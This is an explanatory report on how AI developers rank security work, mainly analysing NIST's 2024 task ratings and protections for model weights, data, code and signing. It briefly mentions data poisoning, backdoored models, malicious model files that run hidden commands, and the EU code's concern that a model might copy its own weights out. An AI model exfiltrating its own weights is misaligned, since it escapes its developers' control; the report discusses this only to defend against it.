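# How AI developers rank, fund and schedule security work

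## What AI developers protect and why they rank the protections

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models. Like any software company, it has to protect its code and servers. It also has to protect large collections of training data and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. Security work aims to stop outsiders and unauthorised insiders from stealing, changing or destroying any of these assets. Developers have more of this work than their staff can do, so they have to decide what to do first, what to do later and what to leave undone.

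Much of the official advice on that decision comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) adapts NIST's general advice on secure software to AI model development. Its inventory of things to protect is a good starting point, though it covers code and data and leaves out what researchers know.

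### The assets and what can happen to them

Theft, tampering and loss damage different properties of information, which security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines its loss as "the unauthorized disclosure of information". Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. Availability means that the people who need the information can get at it. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, a glossary entry on the same standard, describes its loss as a disruption of access or use. Copying a file without permission damages only its confidentiality. The owner still has the file, unchanged, and may never notice the theft.

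Source code is the text of the programs that define a model's structure, prepare its data and run its training. A thief who reads it learns how the developer works and can search it for flaws to exploit later. An intruder who can change it may be able to plant a backdoor in everything the company builds from it. Losing the code is usually less harmful than theft or tampering, because engineers tend to keep several copies.

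Training data are the examples a model learns from. Developers also hold data for testing a model and for adjusting its behaviour after training. Much of this material comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a thief could often get it elsewhere. Tampering is a bigger worry than theft, because an attacker who slips chosen examples into the data ("data poisoning") can teach the model something its developers never intended. Some data, such as health or payment records, are private, and models trained on them become sensitive too. Booth and colleagues advise developers to track which models learned from sensitive data and to consider restricting those models to people who are already allowed to see the data.

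Model weights get the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. To build an equivalent model from scratch, a rival needs the data, the training methods and an enormous amount of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. The thief also escapes the developer's usage limits and monitoring. These are old figures for old models, but the argument depends only on a model costing far more to make than to run.

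Tampering with weights is harder to spot than tampering with code. An engineer can read a program line by line but can learn nothing from reading a file of many billions of numbers, and Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. One partial remedy they list is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anybody alters the file. A hash can reveal changes made to the weights after the developer computed it, but not whether the weights were sound at the time. If the weights are lost, a developer without a spare copy has to train the model again.

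Reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, are easy to overlook. The model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well, so an attacker who alters the scoring changes what that model learns. The damage then appears in a different file from the one the attacker altered. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from both the AI models and the data.

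The training pipeline is the chain of automated programs that takes in data, trains a model, tests it and stores it in a registry. A corrupted pipeline can spoil every model that passes through it. The pipeline depends on the developers' own computers, the training clusters, and the servers for building, testing and distributing software. An intruder on these machines may reach everything that runs on them, often by finding a password stored in readable form, so Booth and colleagues want continuous scanning for such secrets. An intruder can also stop the work, without stealing anything, by taking the machines out of service.

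*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, covers know-how, meaning the techniques and design ideas that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very small. Participants in the study's workshop thought that something like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study draws on 20 experts and does not estimate the cost of any particular theft, so it is better evidence that know-how is hard to contain than for any ranking of know-how against weights.

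### Closed weights, open weights and least privilege

How much the confidentiality of weights matters depends on whether the developer keeps them private (closed weights) or lets anyone download them (open weights). In 2023, OpenAI shared the weights of its most capable models only with its partner Microsoft and gave outsiders access through an API, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

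RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring the confidentiality of weights "for closed models only" and their integrity in every case. A developer that publishes its weights still has to make sure the file people download is the one it trained. Closed models can also become public unintentionally. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

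The basic rule for whatever stays closed is least privilege, which means giving each person, tool or service only the access its work requires. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* describes this access as "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Booth and colleagues apply the rule to code, pipelines, model registries and weights. For weights, they also recommend indirect access only, so that staff can use a model without opening the file, and they ask developers to consider barring all human access.

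Least privilege disrupts work much less when it protects model weights than when it protects architecture. RAND points out that people use weights constantly but seldom need to read the whole file freely, so a developer can have them work through an interface that resists copying. Architecture is harder to restrict because many employees need the details, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers tuning for speed.

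### Who does the work

Booth and colleagues want security duties written into the roles of model developers, model operators and data scientists, with leaders committed to the effort. In practice, at least four groups share these duties. Researchers design and train the models. Infrastructure engineers build and run the machines and pipelines. A security team looks for weaknesses, watches for intruders and responds to them. Managers decide what gets money and time.

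To implement the recommendation on indirect access to weights, an infrastructure engineer has to build the interface, a researcher has to rewrite the experiments that used to open the file directly, and the security team has to test the result and then respond to its alerts. A manager has to accept that another project will be delayed. Much of this work falls on people who would otherwise be improving the next model, and hiring more security specialists does not remove the researcher's share.

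Some of the security work also has to be repeated. Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its developer retrains it or adds a new source of data, and they keep NIST's general requirement that a qualified person from outside the design team review each design. They hope that automated tools, which still have to be built, will eventually do most of the work of securing model development.

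A developer also can't easily put security work off until a quiet month. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft on software in general, states that the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort it spends to reach the same level of protection. If that is right, security work takes the least effort when everyone is busy building.

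### Four meanings of "priority"

When people rank security work, "priority" can mean at least four things. Importance is how much harm a measure prevents. Urgency is how fast the harm grows if nobody acts. Value for money is how much harm a measure prevents per dollar or hour. Place in a sequence depends on which jobs must be finished before others can start or be effective.

A hypothetical AI developer has four security jobs to do: build an interface that keeps staff from copying the model weights, issue login keys (small devices that prove who is signing in), repair a flaw in its login servers that attackers are already exploiting, and make an inventory of its machines and accounts. Each job's benefit is how much it reduces expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost. For example, using invented numbers, if the interface cuts the yearly chance of a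 $200 million theft from 5% to 1%, it reduces expected loss by 4% of $200 million, or $8 million a year.

| Job | Yearly saving in expected loss | Cost | Saving per dollar | Deadline | Needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interface | $8 million | $2 million | $4 | Two months, when the next model finishes training | Login keys |
| Login keys | $3 million | $150,000 | $20 | Six months, when the old login contract ends | Repaired servers |
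| Server repair | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 | This week | Inventory |
| Inventory | $200,000 | $100,000 | $2 | None of its own | Nothing |

Ranked by importance, the jobs are interface, keys, repair, inventory. Ranked by urgency, they are repair, interface, keys, inventory. Ranked by value for money, they are keys, repair, interface, inventory. But they have to be done in the order inventory, repair, keys, interface, which is the reverse of their importance. The inventory ranks last by the first three measures, but no other job can start without it, so it has to be finished early enough for the repair to meet its deadline. The interface is due in two months and comes last in the sequence, so all four jobs have to fit into those two months.

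Official documents have used the word, or a similar one, in more than one of these senses. NIST's *Unofficial Markup SP 800-53, Revision 4, Appendix D* contains draft tables from a catalogue of security controls (specific safeguards) for US federal systems. Its priority codes, P1 to P3, show only the order in which to implement controls, starting with those on which others depend. Emergency lighting has the top code, P1, while continuous monitoring has P3, even though it belongs to all three of the catalogue's baselines, the fixed sets of controls that agencies start from. A reader who took the codes as a measure of importance would conclude that emergency lighting matters more than continuous monitoring. NIST withdrew the final edition, NIST (2013), in September 2021.

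By contrast, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US operators of infrastructure such as water systems, issued its first security goals with a checklist of each measure's cost, impact and complexity, according to Axios' *CISA outlines cyber fixes critical infrastructure can afford to fix* (2022). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* explains that version 2.0 rates cost, impact and ease of implementation. Operators can use these separate ratings to judge a measure's value for money without confusing that with its importance. Urgency comes up mostly in NIST's discussion of newly found flaws, which it wants developers to fix quickly to shorten the attackers' "window of opportunity".

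Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade protection by the strength of the attacker it should stop. They decline to rank the measures within a grade, arguing that the right order depends on each organisation's circumstances.

### Guidance, company policy and law

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, issues some standards that bind federal agencies, but private companies can choose whether to follow its software guidance. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general set of practices for anyone who makes software. The four parts cover preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing software with few flaws, and responding to the flaws that remain. Each practice consists of numbered tasks, such as PS.1.3, which in the AI version is to protect model weights. The tasks describe outcomes, and developers choose the methods. In March 2026 NIST listed version 1.1,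 from February 2022, as the final text, together with the 2024 adaptation for AI.

A company policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself. RAND's example is "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The company's own managers enforce the policy and can usually rewrite it. A law binds the developer whether or not it agrees, and the state can punish violations.

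Voluntary guidance can become a contractual duty. Booth and colleagues suggest that a customer buying an AI system can sign an agreement that names who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to it. They also say that their document is "not a checklist", and ask developers to weigh risk, cost, feasibility and applicability before deciding how much time to spend on each task. They label every task High, Medium or Low as a suggested level of relative importance, which organisations can use to set their own priorities.

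## How NIST rates 48 secure-development tasks

The ratings appear in a twelve-page table in NIST's Special Publication 800-218A, published in 2024. NIST calls the document a profile, meaning a version of its general software framework adapted to one use. The framework itself has no ratings. Its web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, describes each practice as having tasks, examples and references. Booth and colleagues added the ratings for AI developers, along with AI-specific advice and six new tasks.

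### What the labels mean

A task's number gives its place in the table. For example, PS.1.3 is the third task of the first practice in the group Protect Software (PS). The other groups are Prepare the Organization (PO), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV), where a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Together the four groups contain 20 practices and 48 tasks.

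Booth and colleagues define a High task as "critically important for AI model development security compared to other tasks". A Medium task "directly supports AI model development security". A Low task is "beneficial for secure software development", though "generally not more important than most other tasks".

These definitions don't form a consistent scale. The definition of High compares a task with other tasks, while Medium only describes what the task does, and a critically important task presumably supports security directly too. The definition of Low would also fit many Medium tasks, since a task ranked thirtieth out of 48 is not more important than most of the others. High and Medium also refer to the security of AI model development, while Low refers to secure software development in general. A task might therefore be rated Low because it matters little, or because it matters to all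 software and not especially to AI.

The ratings suggest that the second reason plays a part. For ten of the 48 tasks, the table gives no AI-specific advice and refers readers to the general framework. Only one of those ten, the design review by a qualified outsider (PW.2.1), is rated High, compared with 20 of the other 38. An AI developer should therefore hesitate to put off ordinary software security because of a lower rating. Securing engineers' computers (PO.5.2) is one of the ten and is rated Medium, but an intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop may be able to reach the code and data that the High tasks protect.

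| Group | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Protect Software (PS) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All groups | 21 | 22 | 5 | 48 |

Prepare has the largest share of High tasks, at 57%, and Respond has the smallest, at 22%. The two High tasks in Respond are collecting and investigating reports of possible flaws (RV.1.1) and planning and carrying out a response to them (RV.2.2). Respond's Medium tasks include tracing the causes of flaws and having a policy for disclosing them.

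A second set of labels grades the individual pieces of advice within a task. R marks a recommendation, which an organisation should carry out, C a consideration, which it should consider carrying out, and N a note, which only adds information. Each item has its own number, so PO.1.2.R1 is the first recommendation under task PO.1.2. The table contains 59 recommendations, 16 considerations and 11 notes.

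A task's priority can differ from the strength of its AI-specific advice. PO.5.1, a High task, is to separate and protect the environments in which developers build, train and test software, but the AI-specific advice on separating them is only a consideration, qualified by "to the extent feasible". Archiving each release (PS.3.1) is a Low task, but it comes with three recommendations, one of which is to keep documentation of the entire training process. Booth and colleagues give no rule for combining the two ratings, so a developer choosing between a consideration under a High task and a recommendation under a Low one must decide for itself.

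### The six new tasks

| Task | What the developer should do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor how software runs in development environments, to catch suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect the data for training, testing and adjusting models | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters | High |
| PW.3.1 | Check data for poisoning, tampering, bias and lack of variety before using it | High |
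| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and record which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, in training and testing data | Medium |

NIST rates four of these six new tasks High (67%), compared with 17 of the 42 from the general framework (40%). Any software company could adopt the wording of PO.5.3, one of the new tasks, unchanged. Its accompanying advice is specific to AI and recommends monitoring every component that hosts a model, its weights or its training data, and raising an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold.

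### High tasks that depend on lower-rated ones

NIST rates training staff for their security duties (PO.2.2) High and getting senior managers to commit to secure development (PO.2.3) Medium. This is reasonable as a judgement about direct effects, because training teaches engineers how attackers target models and how to respond, whereas a commitment protects nothing until somebody acts on it. But training takes up working hours, and managers decide how staff spend their time. A company whose managers are indifferent to security probably has to get their commitment before it trains staff.

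The two ratings for data raise a similar problem. Checking data for poisoning (PW.3.1) is rated High, while tracking its provenance, meaning its origin and later changes and who made them (PW.3.2), is rated Medium. There is a practical case for the difference, since Booth and colleagues point out that developers do not always know the provenance of their data but can check any data they hold for poisoning. However, the first recommendation under PW.3.1 is to verify the integrity of data and, when known, its provenance. Developers can verify provenance only if someone has recorded it, so part of the High task depends on the Medium one.

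Responding to a flaw (RV.2.2) is rated High, but it depends on first analysing the flaw (RV.2.1), which is rated Medium. The analysis is meant to gather enough information to plan the response. Booth and colleagues also want developers to have criteria for when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. Developers can do this only if they have kept the earlier version and its components, but archiving releases is one of the table's five Low tasks.

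None of this is a mistake if the ratings measure only importance. The inventory in the earlier example of four jobs also ranked last in importance but had to be done first. Using the ratings as a schedule would be a mistake, because a developer that finished all 21 High tasks before starting any others would be verifying records it had not kept and planning responses to flaws it had not analysed.

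NIST rates deciding whether to review human-readable code (PW.7.1) as Medium and carrying out the review (PW.7.2) as High. It rates both deciding whether to test executable code, the form that a computer runs (PW.8.1), and carrying out the tests (PW.8.2) as High. This difference is odd because the two pairs of tasks have the same structure. Perhaps the choice of tests matters more for AI, because people learn about a model mainly by running it, but Booth and colleagues do not give this or any other reason.

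### Build tools and malicious model files

Three of the five Low tasks concern how a company builds its software: creating reusable components in-house (PW.4.2), using compilers and other build tools with good security features (PW.6.1), and configuring those tools properly (PW.6.2). Compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, are not an obvious weak point for most AI developers. But the Low rating for PW.6.1 also covers the table's only advice on safe file formats for models.

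To store or share a trained model, a developer must first turn it into a file, a step called serialization. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions as soon as somebody loads the file. Safer formats hold only the numbers and a description of how they fit together. Booth and colleagues list using secure formats as a consideration under a task rated Low, which is about the weakest level of advice in the table.

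Attackers use this route. Security companies have repeatedly found files on public model-sharing sites that run hidden commands when loaded, and some had got past automated scanners. The commands run with the same access as the person who loaded the file, who may be a researcher working inside a training cluster.

The High tasks give developers some protection. PW.4.4 includes scanning models from outside for malicious content before using them, and PW.7.2 includes scanning all models for malware and backdoors. Developers need these scans even if they use a safe format themselves, because they cannot choose the format in which other people publish and because a safe format does not protect against tampered weights. But a scanner has to recognise an attack to catch it, while a format that cannot contain instructions blocks this kind of attack even when the particular version is new.

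For a company that often downloads models, Low therefore looks like the wrong rating for the advice to use safe formats. The most likely explanation is that the advice was given the rating of a task that is mostly about compilers. The incidents show that the attack is real, but not how often it succeeds or how much it harms victims, so they do not justify a High rating for everyone. A developer that trains its own models and loads no outside files faces little risk from it. But Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider using an existing model instead of creating a new one (PW.4.1), and every developer that does so loads outside files.

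### Turning NIST's ratings into a developer's own

Booth and colleagues expect this sort of disagreement. They call the ratings a starting point and expect organisations to adapt the individual recommendations and omit some. They advise weighing risk, cost, feasibility and applicability, which can change the order of the tasks considerably.

A hypothetical company with two security engineers downloads an open-weight model and trains it further to answer customers' questions. Keeping the original weights confidential is not applicable because they are already public, although the company may want to keep its own altered version private. Checking data for poisoning, a High task, is only partly feasible, because the company can examine the data it adds but probably not the data that the original developer used. Safe file formats matter more because the company loads outsiders' files every week,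 which increases its risk. Cost is another reason to put file formats first if changing them takes a few days and continuously monitoring every development environment would occupy both engineers for months. The company could reasonably do a Low task before several High ones and still follow NIST's advice.

The ratings apply differently again to companies that do not train models. The profile has one set of ratings for organisations that produce models, organisations that build systems on top of them, and organisations that buy those systems. A buyer that reaches a model only through its supplier's service has no weights to protect, so for that buyer PS.1.3 is something to require in a contract.

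NIST's procedure for setting priorities under the general framework also works for the profile. An organisation compares its current outcomes with those in the framework, lists the gaps, and plans how to close them in line with its business needs and approach to risk. NIST also advises organisations to consider whether they can automate a practice, particularly if they have to apply it at scale.

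Booth and colleagues warn that organisations may have to update their cost models to account for AI development, but they supply no cost model or figures. One reason, found in their advice on responding to flaws, is that fixing a trained model may mean rebuilding it, whereas programmers can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines. They want developers to take that time and expense into account. They also ask developers to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and to carry on by other means until they have dealt with its risks.

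Booth and colleagues also note that an organisation's risk-based approach may change as it responds to models with new or greater capabilities. The ratings have not changed since July 2024, so developers have to adjust their priorities themselves.

### What the ratings cannot settle

The main weakness of the ratings as a tool for choosing tasks is that so many tasks are rated High. These make up 44% of the 48 tasks and contain 42 of the 59 recommendations. If a developer can do only half of the High work, the ratings don't help it decide which half. Dropping every Low task would remove only five tasks, since 90% are rated High or Medium.

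Tasks with the same rating can require very different amounts of work. Documenting the security requirements for a company's development systems (PO.1.1) and PO.3.2, which includes building automated tools to secure model development, are both rated High. The first might take a few weeks of meetings, while the second could take a team of engineers a year. The table has no column for cost, duration or deadline, and it doesn't mark which tasks have to come before others, although NIST acknowledges that some practices in the general framework depend on more basic ones.

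The profile also describes what to do but not how to do it. Booth and colleagues say that NIST is considering adding implementation examples in a future version. They tell readers to use the profile only together with the general framework, which has examples for the 42 older tasks. For the six new tasks, developers have only the advice in the table and its references to other guidance.

The profile covers obtaining data, designing, training and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, although some of its advice, such as logging a model's inputs and outputs, remains useful after release. A developer therefore cannot use the ratings to choose between spending on its training cluster and spending on the servers that run its models for customers. The profile also excludes risks other than cybersecurity, such as those to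 privacy and intellectual property, and most of data management.

### How NIST arrived at the ratings

NIST has described how it developed the profile but not how it chose the ratings. NIST (2023) mentions work with other government agencies, a workshop in January 2024, a draft and a round of public comments on a web page created in December 2023 and later updated. Booth and colleagues released the draft on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and published the final text on 26 July. In the final text, they credit developers, researchers and security practitioners from industry and government, and say they gathered this expertise mainly at the workshop. They do not report a vote, a scoring method or an analysis of past attacks.

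The table's references to other guidance do not explain the ratings. Deciding which tests to run on executable code (PW.8.1) is rated High but has no references. Gathering the information needed for security checks (PO.4.2) is rated Low and has four: three to NIST's framework for managing AI risk and one to a list of common weaknesses in applications built on language models.

*Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Jernite welcomed NIST's decision to adapt "things that are proven" to a new context instead of inventing a new idea of security. This is the best argument for trusting the document, but it supports the 42 tasks from the general framework more than the six new ones, which have a shorter record and a larger share of High ratings. It also does not show that anyone has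 tested the ratings. Because no method has been published, the ratings are best read as the judgement of informed people in mid-2024, which an organisation can overrule when it has better evidence about its own risks.

### The profile after the 2025 revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, instructed NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the profile. In a copy of the project page from that month, NIST (2025) still described the profile as supporting the order. By 13 April 2026, NIST had removed that description but still called the profile final.

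The revocation changed little for developers, because they had never been obliged to follow the profile. NIST also did not need the order to keep the profile in circulation. Booth and colleagues cite NIST's responsibilities under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 as the authority for their work. Some of the profile's definitions still come from the order, including that of "dual-use foundation model", a term in the title that roughly means a very large general-purpose model whose abilities could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The profile's glossary reprints this definition, so readers can use the document without the order.

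A later order, Executive Order 14306 (Federal Register, 2025), may affect the profile more. It required NIST to publish a preliminary update of the general framework by 1 December 2025 and a final version within 120 days of the preliminary one. Booth and colleagues published the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December, which put the final deadline at 16 April 2026. NIST planned to finish by 31 March, according to its slides about the update. On 13 April the project page still presented version 1.1 as the final text, and the draft's publication history shows no later version.

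In the draft, Booth and colleagues do not rate the tasks in the general framework. They write that its practices, tasks and examples "are not prioritized", and that their order in the table does not imply a sequence or ranking. They add two practices, one on continuously improving security processes (PO.6, with three tasks) and one on reliable software updates (PS.4, with four). Their list of changes includes none of the six AI tasks, so those tasks would remain only in the profile.

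If NIST finalises the draft as it stands, the general framework will have 49 tasks, seven of which have no rating for AI. The unrated tasks include testing every release thoroughly and sending out updates in stages, which matter to any company that regularly replaces the models its customers use. Developers would have to decide for themselves how the unrated tasks rank against the 48 NIST has already rated. The profile would supplement a superseded version of the framework until NIST revised the profile.

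## How the storage of code, data and weights is rated

Three of the six tasks in the group Protect Software (PS) are about keeping code, data and weights safe inside the company, and Booth and colleagues rate all three High. They give lower ratings to release signatures, provenance records and archives, which developers need mostly after something has gone wrong.

| Task | Rating | Recommended | Only to be considered |
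|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1: store code under least privilege | High | Include models, weights, pipelines and reward models; minimise direct access; store reward models apart from AI models and data; allow only indirect access to weights | Barring all human access to weights; doing all model development in approved environments |
| PS.1.2: protect training, testing and tuning data | High | Monitor integrity and, for non-public data, confidentiality | Storing the data securely for later reference |
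| PS.1.3: protect weights and configuration (the settings stored with them) | High | Keep both apart from data; monitor integrity and, for closed models, confidentiality; restrict access; add further controls in proportion to risk | None |
| PS.2.1: let recipients check a release | Medium | Supply hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation; sign changes to the model | None |
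| PS.3.2: keep provenance records | Medium | Track the model, its components and its derivatives; track models trained on sensitive data | Disclosing where the data came from |
| PS.3.1: archive releases | Low | Track versions of data and training tools; document the choice of model and the training process | None |

### Access to code and weights

PS.1.1 applies least privilege to stored code. Booth and colleagues extend this to models, weights, pipelines and reward models. They add that a developer need not keep all of these in one place or protect them in the same way.

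The task for code also contains the strictest recommendation on access to weights, which is to allow only indirect access. A team that read only PS.1.3, the weights task, would find least privilege there but not this recommendation.

Under least privilege, the storage system checks each account's requests against a list of who may read or change each file, so a thief with one stolen password gets only what that account could reach. Least privilege does not stop someone whose job requires the access, or an intruder who has taken over that person's account. The lists also go out of date as people change teams. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, commit to authorising each person and program that needs access to unreleased weights, and to checking those permissions at least every six months. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that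 developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act.

With indirect access, the weights stay on a server. Researchers send the server requests, such as running the model on some text or continuing its training, and get back only the results. Much of the protection comes from limiting how fast data can leave the server. With a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit does little to protect a one-gigabyte model, which could be copied in 17 minutes. The European Commission's code includes output limits among its measures, along with a security review of any software that can reach the weights.

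An interface does not stop the server's administrators, or an attacker who finds a flaw in the interface, from getting the weights. It also does not stop someone from collecting many outputs and training an imitation of the model on them, which requires no access to the weights.

Barring all human access would keep administrators out, at least until one of them changed the settings. Booth and colleagues probably listed it only as a consideration because engineers sometimes have to open the file to find out why a training run failed. Their wording also covers only people, while signatories to the European Commission's code have to treat the model itself as a possible insider. They commit to running models in closed-off environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out.

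A simpler measure is to keep weights, data and reward models in separate stores with different accounts, so that an intruder in one store still has to break into the next. Without this separation, someone who altered a model could also alter the test data that would have revealed the change. The weak point is the training job, which has to read the data, use the reward model and write the weights, so an intruder who controls its account can reach all three.

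### Stored data

For PS.1.2, monitoring means recording who reads and changes the files and regularly checking that the files still match their hashes. As with weights, the hashes reveal only changes made after they were computed, so the developer needs the analysis in PW.3.1 to catch data poisoned before download.

Keeping the data after training is rated only as a consideration, with the qualification "if feasible". The caution is reasonable because the collections can be very large and a licence or privacy law may require deletion. But in their advice on tracing flaws, Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the data afterwards can help to find the cause. A developer that deletes its data and later discovers a backdoor can't do this. One compromise that takes little storage is to keep a list of every file's hash and source. The list would show whether the training set included a file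 that somebody else had found to be poisoned, though it could not reveal new cases. NIST's newer draft profile for AI has its own ratings for stored data.

### Extra protection for weights

PS.1.3 has four recommendations and no considerations, but it is less strict than that suggests. The fourth recommendation is to add cybersecurity measures in proportion to risk, with encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation and isolated networks given only as examples. A developer that judged its risk to be low and used only hashes would still be following the advice.

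Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. An encrypted file is useless to a thief if the key was stored elsewhere, so RAND also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. The European Commission's code is more specific, calling for at least 256-bit security, with the keys held in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to keep software from copying them.

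Encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them. Signatories to the European code commit to decrypting weights only into temporary memory. This avoids leaving a readable copy on a disk, but an intruder who can read the memory can still take the weights, unless the model runs inside specially protected hardware. Encryption also does not stop anyone from deleting the file. RAND lists integrity among the benefits of encryption, but only methods that add a check value provide it. With other methods, the computer may decrypt an altered file into altered weights without warning.

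A hash, by contrast, detects alteration but not copying, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. The developer also has to protect the recorded hash, since an intruder who can replace both the file and the record will pass the check. To solve that problem, the developer can sign the hash with a private key, creating a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file, but can still copy the file.

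Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve an action, such as moving weights out of storage. It stops a single dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen account. Two employees acting together can defeat it, and it weakens if approvers receive so many requests that they stop reading them. It also does not stop an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the storage server and never makes a request.

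An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks, so remote attackers have no direct way in. An insider can still carry a drive out, and an infected drive can bring malicious software in. The greater limitation is that a model serving customers over the internet needs a network connection, so air gaps suit archives and unreleased models better than products.

None of these measures tracks how many copies of a company's weights exist. The European Commission's list for unreleased weights starts with a registry of every device and location that stores them. Its second item includes alerts when somebody copies them to a device the company does not manage. NIST's nearest equivalent is a note, under the task on archives, which is rated Low, that models may need to be added to an inventory of assets.

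The European measures are also harder to leave out. A signatory can replace any of them with an alternative, but it must achieve the same aim and justify the change to the EU's AI Office. NIST plans to add its own detail through "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned mapping from the catalogue to the model files and practices in the 2024 profile. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlay for developers as only a proposal.

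### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

Tools for signing models have improved since Booth and colleagues chose their ratings. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a signing library built with the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). A standard format followed in June.

A released model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that treats these files as one unit. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The recipient's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list, so a change to any listed file makes the check fail.

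Signing only the weights leaves the other files in a release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other small files that accompany a model, which people often add or edit after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

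NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and signs them just before publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends signing models earlier as well. An insider could change a model between the end of training and publication, and a signature added only at publication would then make the altered version appear authentic.

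Practice in signing and checking models is still unsettled. IBM signs its open-weight Granite models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* calls signing "experimental" and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. Users check the newest models against a certificate and older ones against an IBM email identity. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, one of the company's products automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, which serve the same purpose as hashes, but checking the signature is a separate step. The signature therefore protects only users who take that step. CoSAI advises checking twice, immediately after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

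Even a valid signature proves only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. CoSAI points out that it does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signature can also mislead if the signing key leaks, because anyone who has the key can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Certificates that expire quickly reduce this danger.

The time that signing and checking take is a weaker objection. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that doing both at every stage is impractical on ordinary processors, because the time grows with the size of the model and every round of tuning or compression requires a new signature. The paper proposes a faster method, and stressing the problem strengthens the case for it. In any case, a publisher that signs only finished releases spends this time once per release.

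Compression causes a more serious problem because the original publisher's signature does not cover a compressed copy. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space and often comes from a third party. The third party can sign the copy, but this proves only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original.

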